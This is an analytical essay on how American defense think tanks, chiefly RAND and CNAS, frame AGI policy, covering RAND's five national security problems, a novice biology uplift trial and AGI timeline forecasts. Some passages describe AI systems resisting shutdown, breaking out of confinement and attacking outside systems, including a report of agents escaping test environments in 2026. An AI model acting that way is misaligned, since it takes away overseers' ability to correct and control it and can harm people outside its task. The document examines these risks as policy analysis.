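# How defense think tanks plan for artificial general intelligence

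## What the frameworks are and who writes them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether and when it will arrive. Since 2023, several American defense think tanks have produced frameworks for how a government might prepare for it. These frameworks are lists of problems, sets of scenarios, crisis exercises, formal models and strategies.

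Defense think tanks are planning for events like the one Jim Mitre described to a Senate subcommittee on March 25, 2025. Mitre was then a vice president of RAND, a nonprofit research organization that has advised the US military since the 1940s. He asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million computer programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Mitre did not answer the question in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), but he told the senators that such a model could upset the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace, that AGI was plausible, and that the national security community should plan for it. The other two witnesses in the hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*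 (2025), came from the AI companies Scale AI and Cohere.

### What counts as AGI

Mitre's testimony describes AGI as human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the post by Mitre and Predd that launched RAND's online newsletter on the subject, uses nearly the same words. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI as systems that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes uses "superintelligence" for systems far above humans in practically every field, according to *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Quotidiano del Sud. RAND's definition of AGI covers both. A RAND author and a CNAS author who disagree about what AGI would do for a country may therefore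 mean different systems, one about as able as a good employee and the other better than anyone alive.

Definitions also vary within RAND. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), which covers a RAND strategy game, defines AGI as having abilities equivalent to those of humans across "most, if not all, domains", which is much broader than a wide variety of tasks. On a RAND podcast, *AGI Rideout* (2026), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller used the term more loosely, as shorthand for AI considerably more advanced than today's, as good as or better than humans at a fairly wide range of functions, and able to improve itself with little human involvement. None of the other definitions above includes that last condition. Mueller added that he and his coauthor are not committed to any particular definition, because most of their argument holds for any future AI with similar capabilities.

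He has a point, because Mitre's million programmers would all do the same kind of work, and each would be only as good as a very good human. The model that supplied them might therefore not be AGI under the Tsunami definition, but a government would still have to respond to it.

But defining AGI loosely causes problems, as RAND's exercises have shown. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of sessions in which participants advised the US government on a crisis over AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

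First-mover advantage is what a country gains by building AGI before its rivals, whether or not the gain lasts. As an example of a large advantage, Mitre describes a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that a single strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back. Such an advantage might last a few months, until the rival builds the same capability or repairs its defenses, or it might become a decisive advantage, a lead so large and lasting that rivals can no longer contest it. Arguments for racing usually depend on a decisive advantage, but much of the evidence for them concerns only first-mover advantage.

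Diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries and its adoption across armies, firms and government, weakens the first mover's advantage. In the same testimony, Mitre drew on the political scientist Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation to argue that adopting a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough. If that holds for AGI, a country that develops it second could still gain the advantage, provided its armed forces and companies put it to use faster.

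Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues its own course and its operators cannot stop or correct it. Mitre described how this could happen without malice. A system built to pursue an objective can acquire an incentive to resist shutdown, because it cannot reach the objective if it is switched off. The country that built the system may be the first to suffer, which makes loss of control hard to reconcile with any account of AGI as a prize.

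### The institutions and the people who run them

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. According to Mitre and Predd, it brought together technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists, philosophers and regional specialists to study how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. By October 2025, RAND was publishing the work under the name of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, part of the Global and Emerging Risks division. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* states that the center funds its research from RAND's operating income and gifts from philanthropic supporters. RAND states that donors and grantors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

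Before working on AGI, Mitre held senior posts at the Pentagon for more than a decade. He was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the document that sets the department's priorities, and later advised the deputy secretary of defense on data and AI. His biography in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) lists scenario development and force planning among his Pentagon duties, and his AGI work looks much like the same job applied to a new subject. He no longer runs the division, having become RAND's senior vice president and chief research officer on January 12 (RAND, 2026).

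His successor is Matan Chorev, whose appointment RAND announced in March (*Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). Chorev had been principal deputy director of the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategy office. Joel Predd, Mitre's coauthor, is an engineer who directs the AGI center itself. His associate director, Emma Borden, worked in the Pentagon's policy office from 2021 to 2025, where her posts included principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia (RAND, *Emma Borden*).

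Jason Matheny has been RAND's president since July 2022. Before that he led White House policy on technology and national security, and earlier he directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Jason Matheny*. Judging by RAND's *Leadership*, the trustees above him include former defense secretary Chuck Hagel and former deputy national security adviser Matthew Pottinger.

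CNAS has a similar profile. Its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, worked at the State Department, on the National Security Council staff and for Senator John McCain. CNAS discloses (*Richard Fontaine*) that he also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the AI company's board. So the head of a think tank that advises governments about AGI also helps govern a frontier AI company. Nathaniel Fick, CNAS's chief executive from 2009 to 2012, was the first US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy from 2022 to 2025. CNAS (2026) announced his return as a senior fellow in February. Stokes, who wrote the AGI report, has worked in Congress and served on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president.

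CNAS also runs a wider AI project that covers military AI, computing hardware and Chinese decisionmaking. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, the project's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that RAND also lists among the supporters of its Global and Emerging Risks division.

A third body, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), differs in tone. Its main contribution, *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, is a short brief on how to win an AGI competition with China, whereas RAND and CNAS mostly examine what such a competition would involve.

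Mitre explained why former officials should do this work in an interview, RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). He said that technologists who warn about AI are a little out of their depth on national security, while many people in national security do not know where the technology may be going. RAND wanted to give both groups a common starting point. The careers described above qualify the authors for the national security half of that task. But those careers are little evidence of whether the authors judge the technology correctly, and may incline them to see AGI primarily as a matter between states.

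### What planning means

Writers in this literature plan for AGI without first forecasting its arrival. When asked in that same interview for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, Mitre said he did not know. He added that AGI might happen, and that the consequences would be large enough that it is prudent to think them through. Stokes likewise makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will emerge, and assumes a world in which it exists or is imminent. Mitre and Predd defend the approach by warning that a government that assumed AGI would not happen could find itself "intellectually bankrupt" on the day it appeared.

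This argument seems hard to fault as a reason to think ahead, since doing so takes few resources. It is a weaker reason to do anything expensive or provocative, such as starting a crash program or attacking a rival's data centers, because the case for those depends heavily on how likely AGI is and how soon it might come.

Much of the planning consists of contingency plans, which decide in advance who would do what if an event occurred. In a video that accompanies his testimony, Mitre said that a loss of control and a technological surprise that puts China ahead each deserve such a plan.

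The authors also look for warning signs that it is time to act on their plans. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier systems cross. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, he expects this to be harder in many respects than watching a nuclear program, because chips, data centers, electricity, software and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so finding them does not prove that a secret project exists. Mitre wants military cyber operators to experiment with the newest models so that the government at least knows what American companies have already built.

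Think tanks use exercises to test both people and plans. RAND's center says it has run hundreds of simulations. In the best known, the Day After exercises, participants act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council, and recommend a response to a crisis. Stokes proposes an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

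The remaining use is to test strategies that other people write. When Mitre testified, the Pentagon was starting on a new National Defense Strategy, and he offered senators his five problems as a rubric for judging how well the strategy dealt with AGI.

### The Cold War precedent

RAND did much the same for nuclear weapons. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues there studied whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack on their bases, and concluded that many would not. A few years later Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran political games at RAND in which specialists acted as the governments of the day in an invented crisis. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent chooses, became a standard tool for the same questions.

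Work on AGI strategy draws openly on nuclear strategy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes to model the path to AGI with game theory because it was useful in the early nuclear competition. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes its title from the idea of riding out a nuclear attack, which meant having forces robust enough that a president did not have to respond at once. On the podcast, Mueller described the change they would like to see repeated. In the 1950s many people feared a disarming surprise attack, but by the later 1960s both superpowers had arsenals that could survive a first strike, and crises became less intense because leaders could wait. David Frelinger, who began at RAND as a nuclear analyst, concluded that "time is an asset."

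It is unclear how far the Cold War precedent applies to AGI. Wohlstetter could count bombers and measure distances to bases, while AGI planners are reasoning about a machine that does not yet exist in the form they describe and whose military value is disputed. Another difference, Mitre noted, is that governments are not the ones developing this technology. Mueller thinks the government has only limited ability to influence how fast it advances. The Cold War offers planners methods and some well-studied ways a rivalry can go wrong, but no evidence on how AGI would behave or who would control it.

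### Three assumptions

The frameworks differ in form, but their advice depends heavily on three things that nobody yet knows.

A stipulation cannot settle when AGI will arrive, yet a warning system that takes ten years to build is worth having only if AGI is more than ten years off. Doubt about AGI itself also has a place in these institutions. A 2025 article in The Dispatch, which CNAS carried on its site, called for humility on the grounds that no one knows whether AGI is possible.

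Another is decisiveness, or whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Mitre says AGI might enable a sudden, decisive weapon. Stokes argues that having AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that might sometimes fail.

The last is rivalry with China. In March 2025 Mitre told senators that leading laboratories in the United States, China and elsewhere were "in hot pursuit of AGI." Stokes, writing in August 2026, found that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. If he is right, a strategy that assumes a race to AGI with China could help cause one.

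## RAND's five problems as a test for AGI policy

Mitre based his Senate testimony on a paper of the same title that he and Predd published a month earlier, in February 2025. The five problems are wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts empowered to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability on the way to AGI. In the testimony, Mitre introduces nearly all of them with "might". He gives no probabilities and does not rank them.

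Mitre, Predd and two RAND colleagues took the paper to Harvard in May 2025. According to the event's description, the pace of AGI is so uncertain that strategists struggle to tell which threats and opportunities will appear. A list of problems suits that situation because readers can use it even if they doubt several of its entries.

### A sudden breakthrough or wide adoption

A wonder weapon is a capability that appears suddenly and gives its owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is the cyber capability described earlier, which he calls a "splendid first cyber strike". AGI finds the weaknesses in enemy networks, and its owner exploits all of them at once. The phrase adapts a term from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be launched.

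For this to work, the capability has to arrive suddenly, because a rival with two or three years' warning could prepare. The attacker would also have to be confident of reaching nearly every system that matters on the first attempt, and it could not rehearse on the real target without revealing itself.

Even then, the strike in Mitre's example only stops the enemy from hitting back in cyberspace. A nuclear power would still have its missiles. The capability is decisive only if the strike also disables the systems that command those missiles, or if the victim would not fire them over a cyberattack. Mitre does not say which he assumes. He goes on to list more modest consequences that are easier to believe. A wonder weapon could upset the military balance in particular regions, create proliferation risks and speed up the race.

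Systemic shifts happen without any such surprise. Several countries get access to AGI and their armed forces adopt it at scale, which changes what wins wars. Mitre names three contests that AGI could tip. The first is between hiders and finders. Missile submarines and mobile launchers deter an attack because an enemy cannot locate them all, but AI might be able to if it sifted enough sensor data. The second is between precision and mass, or a few accurate, expensive weapons against many cheap ones. The third is between centralized and decentralized command. AGI's effect there is hard to guess, because it could let a headquarters direct everything or let small units fight well without one.

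A country gains from a shift of this kind only if its armed forces reorganize around the technology, which means retraining officers, buying different equipment and probably closing some units with influential supporters. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more with them. Horowitz's history of military innovation, which Mitre cites on this point, is largely about why some armed forces manage to reorganize and others do not.

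Wonder weapons and systemic shifts rest on different theories of advantage. If a breakthrough decides the contest, a government should concentrate its money and talent on getting there first, keep the work secret, and treat second place as a defeat. If adoption decides it, the government should spread good AI as widely as possible and can accept coming second. Both theories could hold at different times, with a short period of danger after a breakthrough and a longer contest over its use. But a government has only one budget, and officials who want a sprint to AGI and those who would rather spend the money on officer training can each point to a problem on RAND's list.

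### Nonexperts and the laboratory trial

Mitre's third problem is that AGI could become a "malicious mentor". Someone who wants to build a dangerous weapon but lacks the training could get step-by-step explanations from the system, tailored to their circumstances. More people could then build such weapons, including some who might want to use them. Mitre, who was addressing a subcommittee on cybersecurity, gave malware as his example.

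The argument works only if a lack of knowledge is what stops these people now. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he argues that advances in related fields are lowering the practical barriers too. He also mentions AI agents that could carry out some of the tasks themselves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on the biological version of this problem. It reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.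 The participants made a stand-in virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein.

The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols, and taught them only safety and a short course on using AI. They assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

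The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group.

This result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in all. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish, but the work turned out to be much harder than that. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

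The secondary results lean toward a small benefit from AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

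Records of what participants did help explain the gap between these results and the models' high scores on written biology tests. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the weeks, participants using AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

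The trial supports Mitre's caveat more than his warning. The models' explanations did not get many novices through all the steps. This result applies to the models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have released much stronger systems since. None of the models was AGI under any of RAND's definitions. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

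The test was also easier than a real attack because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, both of which would be difficult for a real attacker. It was harder because they had no AI tools connected to automated equipment, which is roughly the kind of help Mitre expects to lower the barriers.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from AI than novices do because they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. If so, the main concern may be people with a year or two of training who lack one particular skill, and RAND's word "nonexperts" draws attention to the wrong group. The trial has little bearing on malware, because an AI system can do that work directly on a computer.

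### Artificial entities and the race itself

The fourth problem concerns an AGI that acts on its own. Mitre asks his audience to imagine a system with advanced programming skills that "breaks out of the box", meaning the computers its operators have confined it to, and begins to act across the internet. If it is also misaligned, behaving in ways its designers did not intend, it could do harm that nobody ordered, and in the extreme case humans could lose control of it.

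Several things would have to go wrong together. The system would need the skill to escape and, if it is a large model, a great deal of computing power to run on afterward, the cost of which someone would usually notice. It would need a goal that conflicted with its operators' wishes. The people defending the networks it moved through, who may have capable AI of their own, would also have to fail to contain it. Escape is less hypothetical than it was when Mitre testified, because in 2026 AI agents got out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Those incidents do not show that an agent could keep running for long on its own, or that it would pursue its own goal if it did.

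Mitre calls such a system an independent actor on the global stage, which goes further than calling it a dangerous malfunction. Governments have long experience of deterring other actors through threats and bargains, but it is unclear what they could threaten an AI system with, or whether they could rely on its promises.

Instability, the last problem, could lead to war even if AGI is never built. As nations and companies race to develop it, tension rises, and one government may come to fear that a rival is about to gain an irreversible advantage. That government might attack first or begin an arms buildup that frightens other countries. According to Mitre, countries' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible and whether the first to build it would gain an advantage could matter as much as the technology itself.

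Before a government acted on this fear, it would have to believe that AGI was achievable, that a rival was close, that the rival's lead would last, and that an attack would prevent it. Doubt about any one of these should make an attack less likely, so governments and think tanks have some reason to be careful about what they say in public. When Mitre tells senators that AGI might yield a decisive weapon, he adds slightly to the problem he is describing.

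A race also makes the problem of artificial entities worse, because a hurried developer is more likely to release a system it does not understand.

### How solving one problem can worsen another

In a June 2025 talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could unintentionally worsen another. This is the most useful idea in the framework, because a policy that seems sensible for one problem may look reckless once the others are considered.

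The simplest case involves systemic shifts and empowered nonexperts. To adopt AGI widely, a country has to give many people access to it, including soldiers, engineers and the staff of small companies. The more people have access, the more likely one of them wants to build a weapon. Restricting the most capable models reduces that risk but also slows adoption.

RAND has also built a mathematical model of the AGI race around a similar conflict. It weighs the perceived benefit of a first-mover advantage against the perceived risks of uncontrolled AGI, misuse by nonexperts and war between great powers. This trade-off includes four of the five problems but does not name the other, systemic shifts, so the model treats the benefit as something a country gains by developing AGI first.

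To see how the conflicts add up, suppose the US government starts a secret crash program to build AGI before China does. It takes over a large share of the country's best chips, hires researchers away from AI companies and classifies the results.

If wonder weapons are possible, the program improves the odds that the United States finds one first. The government would also learn what such a weapon looks like, which is useful even for a country that only wants to defend itself. In the video that accompanies his testimony, Mitre makes a similar but milder recommendation, urging the government to experiment with AI to look for potential pathways to a wonder weapon.

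The program does badly on systemic shifts. Only people with security clearances could use the model, so most of the armed forces would learn nothing about fighting with it. Companies would have lost chips and researchers and received nothing in return. The United States could build AGI first and still adopt advanced AI more slowly than it would have without the program.

The program may only partly address the problem of empowered nonexperts. Amateurs could not use a model locked in a government facility to make weapons, but companies could still sell their own models unless the government restricted those too. The program would also put the most dangerous system in one place, where a spy or a disloyal employee could steal it.

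The effect on the problem of artificial entities is hard to predict. A government could keep its system on an isolated network under heavy guard, which most companies would find expensive. But secrecy would also keep out independent researchers who might notice that the system was misbehaving, and a program created to win a race has a constant incentive to skip tests. If the government trained the model for cyberattacks, it would teach the model the same skills that Mitre's escaping AGI uses.

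The program does worst on instability. The government could classify the research, but it would struggle to hide the data centers, their electricity use and the sudden disappearance of well-known scientists. Chinese intelligence would probably notice these signs and be alarmed, without learning enough to be reassured. If Mitre is right about perceptions, Beijing might then act on what it believed the program could achieve, even if the program was failing.

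So the crash program would help with one of the five problems, worsen two and have uncertain effects on the other two. If the government instead announced the program and shared it with allies, more people could use what it produced and China might find it less threatening, but the United States would give up surprise and make theft easier.

The rubric that Mitre offered senators has no weights and no pass mark, so it would be hard to write a strategy that failed it outright. Someone who thinks a wonder weapon is likely, and that a lead would last long enough to use it, could accept every drawback of the crash program. Someone who thinks adoption decides the contest would see the same drawbacks and very little benefit. To apply the rubric, both would have to say where they disagree, which is valuable in a debate this confused, but it cannot show which of them is right.

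### Where American and Chinese interests overlap

In August 2025 Michael Chase and William Marcellino, two RAND researchers, applied the five problems to US-China relations. They asked where the problems would give the two countries reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. They conclude that AGI in either country's hands could raise the risk of conflict, but that its emergence could also give both governments reasons to reduce that risk together. They think some cooperation would probably help both sides avoid outcomes neither wants, but that it would take deliberate and careful diplomacy.

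Such diplomacy probably has a better chance on some of these problems than on others. Neither Beijing nor Washington gains if an amateur anywhere builds a pathogen, or if an AI system that nobody controls spreads through the internet. Their interests conflict over wonder weapons, which would make one country safer by endangering the other. Systemic shifts are mostly competitive too, although both economies could grow at the same time. Instability is mixed, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war but each would like the other to slow down.

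Cooperation could be difficult even where the two sides' interests overlap. To agree on how to prevent loss of control, they would have to discuss what their most advanced systems can do, which each would want to hide in a contest over wonder weapons. A method for controlling an AI system might also make it more useful as a weapon, since commanders are more willing to deploy something reliable. The two governments would also need to take the danger about equally seriously. If one thought loss of control was a fantasy, it might treat the other's proposals as a trick to slow it down.

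This is a reason to begin with the problem of empowered nonexperts. The two sides could share warnings about terrorist groups, or agree to screen orders for dangerous biological materials, without revealing much about their best models. Such steps would be useful whichever country was ahead, though they would do little about the race itself.

### What the list leaves out

All five problems concern threats to a country's security, nearly all of them from outside its government. None covers the concentration of power at home. A president or a company with exclusive control of AGI might no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers, officials or employees, and that need has often restrained people who wanted to rule without limits. The crash program would put the country's most capable AI under a small group working in secret, and RAND's rubric has no category that would count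 that against the program.

Job loss is also missing. AGI that could do most office work might put millions of people out of work within a few years. This could fit under systemic shifts, since economic turmoil weakens a country against its rivals, but that treats unemployment as a matter of national strength and ignores what it does to the unemployed.

Neither Mitre's testimony nor the post in which Mitre and Predd launched RAND's newsletter gives a reason for leaving these subjects out. The closest thing to a reason is their initiative's guiding question of how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. A researcher who starts from that question will tend to see the government as solving problems, and may be slower to ask what happens when it causes them. Another possible reason is that RAND advises national security officials, who have no authority over unemployment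 insurance.

A later paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), has a broader set of aims, including agency and a global security architecture that keeps competing actors stable enough for the other aims to be possible. Someone using the 2025 list to judge a strategy could similarly add a sixth question about who would control the AGI and who could remove them.

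## How the frameworks deal with the date of AGI's arrival

RAND's five problems don't include dates, and most related work doesn't either. Such work usually assumes, as Stokes's report does, that AGI exists or is near, without estimating how likely that is. RAND sets its crisis games only 12 to 18 months in the future.

In the post that launched RAND's newsletter, Mitre and Predd accept AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a "technically credible possibility". The phrase rules out little more than a probability of zero. One reader could take it to mean 2 percent and another 60 percent, and both could support the same research program, which is presumably part of its appeal. Mitre and Predd also call the threshold to AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable". This makes contingency planning harder, because officials cannot use AGI's arrival as a trigger if nobody can tell when it has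 happened.

Despite the title of *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) write that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, and they tell policymakers to weigh rival strategies with humility and caution. They also give a rough timeframe, saying that leaders should be ready for events that could force themselves on decisionmakers "this decade, if not during this presidential term." They attach no number to this, but the wording implies that they don't expect AGI to be as far off as 2060.

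The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) proposes thresholds that officials could watch for instead of a date, such as a system that automates a large part of research and development or works alone over long periods. The paper records a roundtable held at the US Capitol in September 2025. About 80 people attended, including two members of Congress and experts from RAND. Participants broadly agreed that the risks do not depend on a single moment when AGI arrives. They expected the risks to grow gradually as systems reason better, work with less supervision and contribute more to research.

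Events since then support this view. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 did so before anyone had agreed on whether they counted as AGI. The roundtable is weaker evidence of what experts in general believe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, cohosted and funded it, and its rules barred attributing remarks to speakers.

A government that plans around thresholds still has to decide whether to spend money now on a capability that might be two or twenty years away.

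### The case for starting early

The argument for planning without a date is that preparation takes years and being caught unprepared would be harmful. Suppose a government needs four years to hire technical staff and get them security clearances, build secure testing facilities and agree on who is in charge, but expects only one year of clear warning. To be ready in time, it has to start three years before that warning, when the evidence is still poor, so it cannot wait for a reliable forecast.

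Chorev and Predd support this with history. The September 11 attacks upended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms the trends might take.

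All three examples are surprises that happened. Judging whether planning for the worst is worthwhile also requires counting the threats that governments spent heavily on but that never appeared. In the 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and the United States built up its own forces to counter a lead that did not exist.

The roundtable favored no-regret actions, which are measures worth taking whichever future occurs. Participants argued that uncertainty strengthens the case for such measures, and that planning for a loss of control or for misuse does not require predicting that AGI is imminent. The federation's list includes war games, government staff who can test models independently, regular exchanges of information with AI companies, and a coordination hub partly modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center.

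"No regret" is a little too strong for some of these measures. A war game costs almost nothing, but a new center would need analysts who are now watching other threats, and the government would have some reason to regret moving them if AI turned out to be unremarkable. "Low regret" would be fairer, but someone would have to define how much regret counts as low.

### What it costs to leave out the probability

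Assuming that a scenario will happen is not enough to decide whether preparing for it is worth the cost. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI disaster would cost the United States $1 trillion and that a $2 billion program would reduce the loss by 1 percent. The program would save $10 billion if the disaster happened, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if the probability of the disaster is higher than 20 percent.

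Cheap measures are worth funding under almost any forecast. A $2 million exercise that cut the same loss by 0.01 percent would save $100 million, so it would be worth its cost at any probability above 2 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should therefore fund the exercise but not the $2 billion program.

The 20 percent also refers to the disaster, and AGI could arrive without one. For the disaster's probability to exceed 20 percent, the probability of AGI would have to exceed 40 percent if AGI had a one-in-two chance of causing the disaster, or 80 percent if it had a one-in-four chance.

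The date of AGI's arrival also matters because the program protects the country only while it is running. A program that takes three years to build and lasts for ten would be unfinished if AGI arrived in year two and worn out or obsolete by year 20, so a very early arrival can be as bad as a very late one.

Officials cannot rank AGI against other uses of the defense budget without estimating how likely the threat is. Suppose the Pentagon could spend $2 billion either on an AI program that would save $10 billion if a disaster occurred, or on submarine maintenance with an expected benefit of $4 billion. The AI program is the better choice only if the disaster is more than 40 percent likely. An admiral can support the maintenance request with the number of submarines waiting for repair, but a planner who has only assumed the AGI threat can show only that it would be severe, which does not distinguish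 it from most other threats the Pentagon prepares for.

Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that the Turkish site Kritik Bakis carries as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They write that confident arguments about AI policy rest on hidden assumptions about which future is coming, and that Washington needs a way to choose under uncertainty more than it needs another prediction. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, part of a Mexican university, they want policymakers to name a base case and then test each policy against more dangerous ones. Naming a base case at least commits an author to saying which future is most likely.

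RAND could help with the ranking without making a forecast. For each measure it recommends, it could state the probability at which the measure becomes worthwhile, and readers could then judge whether their own estimate is above or below it.

### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to 2050 and later, partly because forecasters define it differently. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post, compares several of them. The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) in April and May 2026 and found a median of 2050. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of professionals on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it leaves out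 the chance that AGI comes later or never.

At the other extreme, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining the term. Lee points out that nobody will be able to grade this prediction. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

The estimate from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, falls in between. In November 2025 Shapira, introducing a debate on superintelligence, gave the site's estimate for the first fully general AI as 2033. By July 2026 the date shown on the site had moved only slightly, to October 2032.

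Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it could be two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His definition of AGI is demanding because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take AI more seriously, so planners should probably discount it a little.

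The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. One of its milestones is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 the group published a simple model of when this will happen, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup, so the group tracks uplift minus 1, which it assumes doubles at regular intervals.

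The group's Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those guesses, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date of around May 2028.

The starting value is very uncertain, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. If uplift minus 1 starts at 0.04 instead of 1, the date moves to about the spring of 2030. A benefit 25 times smaller delays the milestone by only two years because the date depends mostly on the assumption of steady doubling. Much of the evidence for the doubling comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI helped them, and the AI Futures Project thinks they probably overestimate it.

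In August the group also judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to research might be five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi quotes the group as giving a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi himself puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

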